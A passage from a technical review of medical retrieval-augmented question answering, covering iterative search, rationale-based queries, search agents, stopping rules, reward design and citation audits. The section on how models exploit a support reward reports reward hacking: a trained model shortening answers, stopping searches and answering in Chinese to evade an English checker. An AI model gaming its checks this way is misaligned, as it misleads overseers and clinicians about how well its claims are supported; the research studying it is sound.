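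More rounds tended to help on MedQA, and writing more queries per round made accuracy rise faster and level off sooner. On MMLU-Med, accuracy levelled off or began to fall after one or two rounds. Most MMLU-Med questions need only a single fact, so the first search usually finds it if the collection has it, and later rounds mostly add irrelevant text. More rounds can still help with the few questions that are patient cases. In one, the correct next step for a woman with abdominal pain was a CT scan. Llama first wrote queries about two possible causes, identified diverticulitis from the answers, and then wrote a query about how it looks on a CT scan.

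The number of model calls for each question is

calls = *m* + *mn* + 1.

Three rounds of three queries require 9 searches and 13 model calls: 3 to write the queries, 9 to answer them and 1 to give the final answer. Standard RAG requires one search and one call. If each search returned 32 passages, as MedRAG's did by default, the prompts for the nine answering calls would contain about 63,000 tokens of documents in total.

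The delay grows less than the number of calls, since the queries in one round can run at the same time. Three rounds of three queries take seven steps in sequence. The cisplatin case took four rounds of one query, for a total of nine calls, but each call had to wait for the one before it. If speed matters more than the number of calls, it makes sense to use few rounds with several queries each, as long as the question doesn't need a long chain of searches.

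Some of the gain might come from the extra computation rather than the documents. A fair control would have the model reason 13 times without searching and take the most common answer. Xiong and colleagues quote a score for repeated reasoning, but it comes from another group's tests under different conditions, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the documents.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, reran both systems with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. i-MedRAG scored 65.7% on MedQA and 77.5% on MMLU-Med, compared with 63.2% and 76.4% for MedRAG. i-MedRAG scored higher in the original study too, but its gain on MedQA was much smaller with Qwen than with Llama.

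### Errors that pass from round to round

In step 5 of i-MedRAG, the model receives its own earlier answers but not the passages they were based on. If it misread a passage in round 1, the misreading enters the history as a plain statement, and the final step has no passage to check it against.

The second answer in the cisplatin case probably contains a misreading of this kind. Granulomatous infections are a known complication of BCG, a weakened live bacterium that doctors put into the bladder to treat early tumours. BCG isn't chemotherapy, and doctors don't use it as the neoadjuvant treatment the query asked about. A search for bladder cancer drugs could easily return a passage on BCG, and the model seems to have listed BCG's complications as side effects of chemotherapy. This didn't affect the final answer, which depended only on rounds 3 and 4.

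An error in round 3 would have been much worse. Suppose the model had named paclitaxel, a cancer drug that stabilises the fibres (microtubules) that pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. In round 4, it would have searched for paclitaxel's mechanism, found accurate passages and reported them correctly. It would then have chosen "Hyperstabilization of microtubules", one of the four options, with apparently good evidence. A checker that compared the round 4 answer with its passages would have found full support, because the only unsupported statement, the link between this patient and paclitaxel, would have been made in round 3.

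Errors also compound across rounds. If an answer depends on two rounds, each right 90% of the time, and nothing corrects a mistake, both will be right only about 81% of the time.

Chen, Zhang and Cai measured how often such systems make unsupported claims when answering 800 exam questions. They counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or if its cited text didn't entail it, as judged by GPT-5.5.

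| System | Average accuracy on four exam sets | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard RAG | 59.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedRAG | 66.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, i-MedRAG | 68.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o, free to search repeatedly | 84.3% | 8.8% |

Alternating between searching and reasoning thus made little difference to how well the sources supported the claims, at least with a small model. Training can make that support much worse. When training rewarded a Qwen2.5-7B search agent only for right answers, 31.8% of its claims lacked support.

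Xiong and colleagues carried answers forward instead of passages because models could accept only limited input. That limit matters less now, but giving the final step every passage from nine searches would include a lot of irrelevant text. A reasonable compromise is to store each intermediate answer with the sentence that supports it and an identifier for the passage. The final step can then cite a real source, and a reader can trace the reasoning back to it. It would also help to check each answer against its passages before adding it to the history, and to keep answers such as "the passages don't say", which led the model to try something else in round 1.

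### Searching with a draft of the reasoning

Reasoning first and then searching only once takes less compute. In *Rationale-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, Sohn, Park and colleagues (2024) have the model work through the question without documents, then use this draft rationale as the search query. Kim and colleagues later did the same in their repaired pipeline.

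The system, called RAG², leaves the original question out of the search because the two together exceeded the search tool's maximum length and gave worse results in early tests. It takes equal numbers of passages from PubMed abstracts, full-text papers, textbooks and clinical guidelines, so that the largest collections don't crowd out the others. A second model then ranks the passages against the original question, and a small filter removes those that look unhelpful.

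To train the filter, Sohn and colleagues needed to know which passages help the model. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one are a crude signal, since many passages leave the answer as it was. They therefore also measured perplexity, which falls as the model assigns a text higher probability. For a text of *L* tokens,

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*L*) Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₍<ᵢ₎)).

They compared the perplexity of the model's rationale with and without a passage *d*:

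ΔPPL = PPL(*x*) − PPL(*x*, *d*) ≥ τ.

The threshold τ selects the quarter of passages that lower perplexity the most. Lower perplexity means the model is more confident, but a confident model can still be wrong, so the researchers combined perplexity with whether the answer was correct.

The table shows what changing the query does when the system retrieves just one passage, and what the full system achieves.

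| Model | Test set | No search | Search with the question | Search with the rationale | Full RAG² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MedQA | 57.7% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| | MedMCQA | 53.5% | 51.3% | 52.1% | 59.4% |
| | MMLU-Med | 69.5% | 65.8% | 70.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o | MedQA | 88.5% | 86.6% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| | MedMCQA | 76.7% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| | MMLU-Med | 92.8% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 92.5% |

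The rationale was the better query in every row, but with one passage it barely made up for the harm from searching. Gains were larger with more passages and the filter, mainly for the weaker model.

The quality of the draft rationale also matters. Llama scored 63.4% on MedQA when it searched with its own rationales and 73.6% when it searched with GPT-4o's. Part of this increase may come from GPT-4o's answers, since a rationale that names the right disease will retrieve passages about that disease, which Llama then only has to read. GPT-4o scored 87.4% when it searched with Llama's rationales, slightly below its score without search.

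Sohn and colleagues give an example in which a retrieved passage misled the model. A man with chronic lung disease was struggling to breathe, and the right next step was BiPAP, which supports breathing through a mask. Without documents, the model chose to put a tube in his windpipe. A search using the model's rationale then returned an accurate passage about a collapsed lung under pressure, an emergency the patient didn't have, and the model chose to put a needle in his chest. After the filter removed that passage, the model chose BiPAP. The researchers also recognise that a wrong rationale can bring in misleading evidence, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

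Rationale-based search is better than i-MedRAG in that it needs only two main model calls and the model sees the passages when it gives its final answer. But the first draft must already contain the missing link. GPT-3.5's draft on the bladder cancer case didn't identify the drug, so it would have been a poor query. i-MedRAG could recover because the model tried another query when the first ones failed. Another option is to train the reasoning that produces the query, as in *RAR²* (2025).

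Stronger models can often supply the link from memory. Jung, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA* (2026). They used MedHopQA, which has 10,000 questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They compared rationales with Query2Doc, in which the model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question and the system searches for real passages like it. A third method let the model search the web. The scores are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

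| Model | Query2Doc | Rationale | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 80% | 81% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 85% | 85% |

A strong model could thus answer most of these multi-step questions after a single search of Wikipedia. But the system passed the model 200 chunks of text each time, far more than the medical systems of 2024 used. The study didn't include a loop like i-MedRAG's, so it can't show whether follow-up queries would have helped.

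Jung and colleagues then had a model choose among the three answers. When GPT-5.2 chose among Gemini's answers, the score was 87%, the same as for Query2Doc alone. When Gemini chose among its own answers, the score fell to 84%, apparently because Gemini relied too heavily on the web-search answer. They argue that comparing the answers still produces better explanations, but they support this with case studies rather than a measurement. In 2.7% of cases, GPT-5.2 rejected all three answers and wrote its own from stored knowledge. A medical system that does this should tell the reader that no document supports the answer.

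### Page images and a memory

Splitting a paper into text passages can ruin a dosage table, because the numbers lose their rows and columns. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, avoid this by searching pictures of whole pages. Their system, MedVRAG, holds about 350,000 page images from 18,000 papers and works in up to three rounds:

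1. A visual search tool compares the query with the page images and selects 2,000 pages.
2. A language model reads short summaries of those pages and keeps the best 100.
3. A model that can read images receives the top 10 pages, the top 20 summaries and a memory of earlier rounds.
4. It either answers or writes a new query with notes on what it has found. The notes go into the memory, and the next round starts.
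5. In the third round it has to answer.

In one example, the question is which side effect is most important to monitor in a patient with lupus who starts hydroxychloroquine. The first search found pages on the drug's uses and doses but nothing on monitoring. The model then searched for eye damage and screening guidelines, found a page with a monitoring schedule, and answered that doctors should watch for damage to the retina. The second search already mentioned eye damage, so the idea clearly came from the model's stored knowledge. The page gives the reader a useful source for the answer, but it is hard to judge how much the model relied on it.

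The researchers added one component at a time to the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

| Version | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MMLU-Med | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.4% | 62.4% | 73.7% | 83.7% | 72.8% |
| Text passages, one round | 74.8% | 66.2% | 73.3% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| Page images, one round | 75.8% | 67.0% | 74.9% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| Page images, up to three rounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 77.0% | 88.4% | 77.6% |
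| The same with memory | 79.4% | 69.2% | 77.2% | 88.6% | 78.6% |

Each component of MedVRAG added a little, but all the figures come from a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance. Iteration added 1.6 points on MMLU-Med, a larger gain than i-MedRAG's. This may be because MedVRAG can stop early, and it answered 62% of MMLU-Med questions in the first round. i-MedRAG puts every question through all *m* rounds, even if the first search has already found the fact.

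The memory labels each finding with the round it came from but not the page, so someone checking an early finding would have to look through the ten pages of that round. This is still better than i-MedRAG's history. The model also sees page images when it answers, but only those from the latest round. Chen, Shi and colleagues sorted the system's errors on MedQA by cause and attributed about 15% to "round drift", where a new query moved away from the topic. In another 30%, the model had a relevant page and misread it. The rest were failures to find or keep a relevant page. One person did the sorting, so the shares are approximate.

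The designs differ most in what the model can see when it writes the final answer.

| Design | Searches | Main model calls | Evidence in the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 1 | 1 | The passages |
| Rationale as query | 1 | 2 | The passages that the filter kept |
| IRCoT | 1, plus up to 1 per sentence of reasoning | 1 per sentence, plus 1 | Up to 15 collected paragraphs |
| i-MedRAG, three rounds of three queries | 9 | 13 | Nine queries with the model's own answers |
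| MedVRAG | Up to 3 | Up to 3, plus the filter | Pages from the last round, notes from earlier ones |

### Medical search agents in 2026

A search agent decides when to search, what to search for and which web pages to open, often over many rounds. In *DEEPMED*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a general agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, on medical questions and then built a medical one, DeepMed. The table compares each agent with the reasoning model it came from. HLE-Med is the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists.

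| Test set | Qwen3-30B, no search | Tongyi-DeepResearch | Qwen3-14B, no search | DeepMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.1% | 87.9% | 82.2% | 88.2% |
| PubMedQA | 76.0% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| MedMCQA | 73.1% | 75.2% | 68.2% | 82.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 26.4% | 35.4% | 22.4% | 36.1% |
| HLE-Med | 14.8% | 28.2% | 12.8% | 26.8% |

The general agent did not improve on MedQA but improved a lot on the two hardest sets, the same pattern that single searches show. DeepMed improved on every set, but its training included thousands of medical exam questions, so the gains can't all be attributed to searching. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent for Chinese medical questions. The agent outperformed open models of comparable size on a test they wrote with medical experts.

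These comparisons mostly measure whether the answers are correct. *BRIDGE* (2026) improves on this by also having GPT-5.6 Luna score the quality of the reasoning, but a high score from a model judge doesn't show that the reasoning rests on its sources.

Wang and colleagues also describe a failure they call "over-evidence", in which the agent has an answer but keeps searching to confirm it. Each search adds text to the input, which makes the useful evidence harder to use and can lead to more searching.

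### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, and the benefit of each extra round falls quickly. On MedQA, MedVRAG's second round corrected about 7.6% of the errors left after the first, while the third corrected about 2.5%. One round took 16 seconds on four A100 processors, and three took 48. Stopping after two would keep about three quarters of the benefit of the extra rounds.

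Luo (2026) studied the problem in more detail in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, using 200 general-knowledge questions and an agent that could search up to four times. When the number of searches was fixed, accuracy was 18.5% with no searches and 34%, 43%, 46% and 47% with one, two, three and four. But 27% of the agent's searches came when it could already have answered correctly. These searches only wasted time on 60 questions, but on another 10 the agent ended with a wrong answer after having the right one available. An ideal stopping rule would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%.

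No real rule comes close to that. Luo trained a small model to judge when the agent had enough evidence, and tested it on 800 other questions. It saved only 3.7% of the searches, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. Of its 69 early stops, 27 (39%) came when the agent couldn't yet give the right answer. Most of those 27 didn't turn a right final answer into a wrong one, since the agent would often have failed anyway, but that error rate is far too high for a medical system. *Stop-RAG* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) had more success with a trained rule, which beat both a fixed number of rounds and asking the model whether to stop, again on general questions.

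Other rules depend on whether the answer has stopped changing. DeepMed's monitor records the agent's current answer and ends the search if that answer stays the same for a set number of rounds. The rule in *TASR* (2026) requires the same answer twice in a row and a sufficient margin between the model's top options. The margin must be calibrated, but the model needs no training. The rule was selected by comparing 381 candidates, and it caused no significant loss of accuracy with other search tools or a larger model. The margin may be less useful in medicine. She et al. found that it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones on MedXpertQA, where searching helped most.

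A wrong answer can also stay unchanged, for example if the agent settles on the wrong disease in round 1 and every later search is about that disease. These rules are therefore more useful for saving money than for catching mistakes.

Stopping rules based only on the answer can also end the search with nothing to cite, because a model may produce the right answer before it searches. For a system that has to show its evidence, it makes more sense to stop when each important statement in the answer has a supporting passage, with a limit of two or three rounds in case that never happens. Luo's experiments offer some support for asking what is missing. When the judge had to list the missing information instead of just deciding whether the evidence was sufficient, its wrong decisions to stop fell from 99 to 24. If items remain on the list when the rounds run out, the system can show them to the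 reader as points for which it found no source.

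## Shaping the reasoning by template or by training

A builder can shape how a model reasons from its passages by writing a template, a fixed set of reasoning steps, into the prompt, or by training the model to reason in the desired way. A template works with any model, including those available only as an online service. Training requires access to the model's parameters, thousands of questions and a lot of computing. Both can raise exam scores, but evaluations of the main 2025 designs scored little besides the answer, so they give almost no evidence that the reasoning rests on its sources.

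### A template for clinical reasoning

Wang, Khatibi and Rahmani (2025), in *MedCoT-RAG*, based their template on how doctors reach a diagnosis. The prompt contains the retrieved passages and tells the model to work through four steps:

1. Symptom analysis: pick out the important clinical features.
2. Causal pathophysiology: explain what process in the body could produce them.
3. Differential diagnosis: compare the diseases that would fit.
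4. Evidence synthesis: combine the evidence into a justified answer.

The search also favours passages about causes. The score of a passage *d* for a question *q* is

*s*(*d*, *q*) = α · sim(*q*, *d*) + β · ψ(*d*),

where sim is the similarity of their MedCPT vectors, and ψ is a weighted count of causal wording such as "leads to" or "causes", adjusted for the passage's length. The weights α and β set the balance, and the model receives the top five passages. Since ψ doesn't depend on the question, a passage on the causes of gout gets the same bonus when the patient has asthma. Only the similarity term can keep it out.

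The researchers tested Llama-3-8B on MedQA, MMLU-Med and 618 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a test based on biomedical research. RGAR, one of the baselines, repeatedly revises its search queries.

| Method | MedQA | MMLU-Med | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 53.3% | 67.8% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought, no retrieval | 57.8% | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| Basic RAG | 56.5% | 68.7% | 62.5% |
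| MedCPT search | 54.6% | 62.5% | 62.9% |
| MedCPT search and ordinary chain-of-thought | 60.6% | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| RGAR | 58.8% | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| RAG² | 64.3% | 74.3% | 72.3% |
| MedCoT-RAG | 70.1% | 74.4% | 73.5% |

MedCoT-RAG's gain over RAG² is substantial only on MedQA. On MMLU-Med the gain is about one question, and Sohn and colleagues reported 74.8% for RAG² with Llama-3-8B, which is higher than MedCoT-RAG's score. The abstract gives gains of up to 10.3% over basic RAG and 6.4% over more advanced methods. These figures don't match the table, where the largest gains are 13.6 points over basic RAG and 5.8 points over RAG².

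It isn't clear that the template caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues didn't test it with ordinary retrieval, or test the causal search with an ordinary prompt. The full system scored 9.4 points higher on BioASQ than MedCPT search with ordinary chain-of-thought, almost the same gain as on MedQA. BioASQ's yes/no questions about research often have no patient to diagnose, so the diagnostic steps may not explain the gain.

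The evaluation scores only answers, so it measures neither support nor reliance. The researchers say the reasoning is easier to interpret, but they base this on reading some outputs. The model could fill the "evidence synthesis" step with facts from memory and get the same score. It also had to fit its response into 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which left little room to discuss evidence. The fixed steps may still help a reader find a part of the argument, but the researchers didn't measure this.

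### Training on preferred reasoning

*RAR²* takes up the idea of searching with a draft of the reasoning and trains the model to write better drafts. The researchers call each draft a "thought". They sampled thoughts and answers from Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA's 10,000 training questions, then labelled them by what happened next:

1. The model writes up to 15 thoughts about what knowledge the question requires.
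2. For each thought, the model gives an answer directly, without documents.
3. The system searches with the thought, retrieves 32 passages, and has the model answer from those.
4. A thought counts as "chosen" only if both answers are right.
5. The model also samples five answers from the retrieved passages. An answer counts as "chosen" if it is right.

This produced 4,000 pairs of thoughts and 8,000 pairs of answers, each with one chosen and one rejected text. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen text *y*⁺ more likely relative to the rejected text *y*⁻. Its standard loss is

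*L* = −log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)] − β log[π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)]),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from the original.

The rule for thoughts has an odd consequence.

| Answer from the thought alone | Answer after retrieval | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Chosen |
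| Right | Wrong | Rejected |
| Wrong | Right | Rejected |
| Wrong | Wrong | Rejected |

In the third row, the documents corrected the model, which is the purpose of retrieval, but the rule rejects this case. Every chosen thought already leads to the right answer without documents. The rule makes sense if the aim is a thought that is both correct and a good query, but it gives the model no incentive to rely on the documents it retrieves.

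| Test set | No retrieval | Search with a thought, untrained | Search with a thought, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 57.8% | 64.9% | 76.4% |
| MedMCQA | 54.7% | 63.7% | 65.7% |
| MMLU-Med | 78.4% | 78.7% | 86.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.8% | 50.5% | 56.2% |
| Medbullets (clinical exam questions) | 39.3% | 47.4% | 57.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.3% | 17.6% | 21.0% |
| Average | 47.2% | 54.3% | 60.5% |

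Searching with a thought added 7.1 points on average before any training, and training added another 6.2. For comparison, i-MedRAG averaged 51.8% with the same model. Training reached 58.9% with the answer pairs alone and 58.0% with the thought pairs alone, so the gains from the two kinds of pair overlap.

The study doesn't test the trained model without its documents. Training on thousands of exam questions could improve the model's medical reasoning even if it ignored every passage, so it's unclear how much of the second gain involves retrieval. The preference labels would have allowed a rough check, since they record how often documents turned a wrong answer into a right one. Both the labels and the evaluation depend only on whether answers are right, and the study doesn't measure whether the documents support the reasoning or whether the model relies on them.

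### Training in three stages

*Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers trained on 10,521 questions, mostly from exams, which they rewrote without answer options. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, supplied about five reference solutions per question.

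Training first develops reasoning, then retrieval, then both together, with different rewards at each stage. To compare a new attempt with a reference solution, another model breaks the reasoning into facts of the form "entity, relation, entity", such as "cisplatin, damages, DNA". It also marks whether each fact was retrieved or came from the model being trained.

| Reward | Stage | What it scores |
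|---|---|---|
| Format | 1, 2, 3 | 1 if the response follows the required layout, otherwise 0 |
| Answer | 1, 2, 3 | 2 if right, 1 if partly right, 0 if wrong |
| Meaning | 1 | Similarity between the vectors of the reasoning and the closest reference |
| Coverage | 1 | Overlap with a reference's medical entities and relations |
| Logic | 1 | Overlap with a reference's chains of linked facts, with longer chains counting more |
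| Number of searches | 1 | 1 for three or more searches, otherwise 0 |
| Evidence quality | 2 | The average strength of the retrieved documents, from 6 for the strongest type of evidence to 1 for the weakest |
| Evidence breadth | 2 | The share of facts in the reasoning marked as retrieved |

The program normalises these components and adds them up. Evidence breadth comes closest to measuring reliance on the passages. If the reasoning contains ten facts and six are marked "retrieved", the raw score is 0.6. But copying irrelevant facts from the passages would also raise the score, and it doesn't test whether the answer would change without the passages. Evidence quality rewards a strong type of study even if the study concerns the wrong disease. The stage 1 rewards measure resemblance to a good solution, which a model can achieve from memory. Stage 3 rewards only the format and the answer,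 so the model could lose any habits of using evidence that it learned in stage 2.

The results are averages of nine scores from exams, rare-disease cases and open-ended health questions. The researchers reran ReSearch, a general method for training search agents on final answers, using their own medical data.

| Model | No training or retrieval | Trained on worked solutions | ReSearch | Med-R³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
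| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 47.1% | 50.9% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7% | 43.9% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.4% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 64.4% |

ReSearch is the fairest comparison, and Med-R³ beat it by 5 to 9 points. The untrained models' scores look too low. Llama-3.1-8B gets 31.2% on MedQA here, less than half of what Kim and colleagues measured, although the missing answer options might explain some of the gap. The paper's headline percentages are relative, so the "12.22%" lead of Qwen3-8B over GPT-4o-mini is 6.8 points.

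Lu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time with Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 56.0% with the full method. Using all the rewards at once gave 53.3%. Leaving out stage 1, 2 or 3 gave 51.8%, 52.6% or 54.3%. Of the individual rewards, removing coverage lowered the average most, to 52.6%, while removing evidence breadth lowered it to 53.7%. This is decent evidence that the medical rewards help accuracy. Their effect on how well the sources support the rationale is unknown, because the evaluation doesn't check the rationale. DeepSeek-V3 graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning what that grader accepts.

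### How a right answer protects a bad rationale

Med-R³ and many other systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* earns the reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / sd(*R*).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and six are right. Three of the six take their reasons from the passages, while the other three answer from memory and attach citations that don't support the answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, all six right attempts get an advantage of 0.58 and the two wrong ones get −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the rationales with unsupportive citations as much as the ones based on the passages. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the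 model learns nothing from the question, however bad the rationales are.

Training can also make the rationales worse. If the model is right more often when it answers from memory than when it relies on noisy passages, attempts whose rationales play no part in the answer get more reward on average, and training favours them. This probably explains why the share of unsupported claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8% when Chen and colleagues trained the answer-only version of MedAgent-R1, their search agent.

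One of their examples is a man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years earlier. The answer-only model found one guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then stated from memory that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model earned full reward, but a doctor who believed the rationale would greatly overestimate one of the drug's benefits.

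Answer-based rewards are still used. In QuarkMedSearch, Lin and colleagues reward the model only if its answer is right, and the size of the reward depends on whether the formatting is correct. They chose this rule because the model had learned to exploit a looser one. The new rule stops the model from earning points for format alone, but it doesn't check the evidence.

### Making the reward depend on support

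The obvious remedy is to withhold credit for a right answer unless its claims have support. In the full version of MedAgent-R1, the model writes a short evidence summary before its answer, with a citation for each claim. A small language model then estimates the probability that the cited text entails the claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support score *r*ₛ is their average. If any claim falls short or has no citation, *r*ₛ is −0.5. The total reward is

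*R* = *r*ₐ · 1[*r*ₛ > 0] + 0.5*r*ₛ + 0.2*r*ᵥ − 0.1 · min(*T*/8, 1).

Here *r*ₐ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *r*ᵥ is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and *T* is the number of searches. The bracket equals 1 if the support score is positive and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages the model from collecting so many passages that at least one supports each claim by chance.

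For three relevant searches and an average support of 0.9 where every claim passes, the formula gives these rewards:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim supported | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| At least one claim unsupported | −0.09 | −0.09 |

A right answer with one unsupported claim therefore earns no more than a wrong answer that also has one, and less than a wrong answer whose claims are all supported. This creates a strong incentive to cite properly, and it didn't reduce accuracy.

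| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy on four exam sets | Claims without a supporting citation | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| With a support bonus but no gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| With the gate and the bonus | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Evidence completeness compares the model's claims with those that physicians considered necessary, on a scale from 0 to 100. A version with 14 billion parameters had an accuracy of 78.4%, and 4.3% of its claims were unsupported. GPT-5.5, which was not used in the reinforcement learning, judged the citations and agreed with physicians on 91.3% of 300 sampled claims. Doubling the weight on support raised completeness to 86.2 but lowered accuracy to 74.1%, as the model began to hedge.

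These results also show that prompt instructions are not enough to keep reasoning within its sources, at least for a small model. The agent's prompt required a citation for every factual claim and prohibited going beyond the retrieved text, but after training on worked examples alone, about one claim in six still lacked support.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward measures support, not reliance, and they tested reliance separately by swapping the retrieved text. The reward also covers only the evidence summary. In their diabetes example, the fully trained model's answer recommends 10 mg of empagliflozin a day, but none of the three retrieved texts they print gives a dose. A builder could extend the same check to the final answer.

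### Other rewards for using evidence

Adding a support reward to the answer reward is simpler than a gate, but it lets an unsupported right answer keep some credit. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for heart diagnoses, giving support twice the weight of correctness. The evidence was mainly the patient's own record, and retrieved documents were optional. With Llama-3.2-3B, the F1 score for the top three diagnoses, which combines precision and recall, rose from 37.0 to 54.5. The share of diagnoses that were both right and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. This second gain may be partly an artefact, because the evaluation used the same support score that training had rewarded.

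A reward can also score the reasoning at each step. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the five steps of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. A language model judged each reasoning step against the relevant items on a 15-item checklist. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 61.2% accuracy on seven test sets, compared with 56.5% when trained on answers alone. More than half of that gain came from one test of medical calculations, but a smaller model's gain, from 41.0% to 47.8%, was spread more evenly across the tests.

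Training raised the larger model's score for appraising evidence from 26.1 to 48.5, which shows that the model learned what the checklist rewarded. Zhang and colleagues caution that a model may satisfy the checklist and still make unsupported claims. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) adds a reward for sound logic, as judged by another model. The same concern applies there, because a logical argument can start from a false or invented fact.

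Outside medicine, *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded agents for reasoning that followed from the text they had just retrieved, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives an extra reward only for right answers. To earn all of it, the agent must identify every hidden entity in the question and cite pages that link them to the answer. That requirement would be useful in the cisplatin case, where the most dangerous error was an unsupported link between the patient and a drug.

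### How models exploit a support reward

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) show how rewarding a model for supported claims can fail. They multiplied the reward for a good answer by a factor that rose with supported claims and fell with contradicted ones. One checker that had been accurate on standard tests labeled over 97% of claims neutral, whatever the evidence, so the factor hardly changed and the model learned nothing about support from it.

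A stronger checker, GPT-4o-mini, led the model to take a series of shortcuts. Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be contradicted. Asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model replied with one short sentence whose only claim passed the check. When the researchers penalised short answers, the model stopped searching on 98% of questions. After they added a bonus for searching and later limited the number of searches, it began to answer in Chinese, which the English-language checker couldn't handle properly.

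A smaller checker trained on clinical text avoided these shortcuts, and answers produced with it were about as similar to doctors' reference answers as those produced with the stronger checker. But Ji and colleagues ran each setup only once, and they report the support rate with the smaller checker as both 54% and about 80%, so it's hard to say which checker led to better-supported answers.

MedAgent-R1 blocks some of these shortcuts. An agent that doesn't search gets the −0.5 support score, and the completeness measure would show if answers had become too short. The support rate can rise while answers lose information the reader needs, so anyone who trains on a support reward should track answer length, the number of claims and the number of searches throughout training, and evaluate the result with a different checker.

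## Checking that each claim is supported by its source

Training with a support reward requires an automatic checker, and the same kind of checker can audit a finished system. The audit splits a response into claims and compares each claim with the sources the response cites. This measures whether the sources support the claims, but not whether the claims are true or whether the system relied on the sources to reach its answer.

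### The steps of an audit

1. Split the response into claims.
2. Open each cited source and find the text that the citation refers to. A reference that doesn't exist fails here.
3. Judge whether that text fully supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or has no bearing on it.
4. Add up the verdicts.

Splitting matters because one sentence can contain several claims. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence stating that, among people with two copies of a certain gene variant, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women have disease from iron overload. This sentence makes two claims, and a source that gives only the men's figure supports only the first.

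A program can do part of step 2. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an automatic lookup of a PubMed number takes less than ten seconds, while a person needs two to five minutes to trace and check a reference that gives only an author and a year. A system that cites PubMed numbers is therefore much faster to audit.

Step 3 is the hardest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, give the example of a response that advised a woman to take 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quoted guideline text gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so it supported the claim only in part. Other texts would have led to other verdicts:

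| Verdict | What the cited text might contain |
|---|---|
| Fully supported | The dose, the starting week and the purpose |
| Partly supported | The dose and the purpose, but no starting week |
| Not supported | Advice on diet in pregnancy that doesn't mention aspirin |
| Contradicted | Advice to start in a different week |

### Three ways to add up the verdicts

Let *N* be the number of claims in a response, *C* the number with a citation, and *S* the number whose citations fully support them.

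- Citation precision is *S*/*C*, the share of cited claims that have support.
- The supported share of all claims is *S*/*N*.
- The share of fully supported responses is the share in which *S* = *N*.

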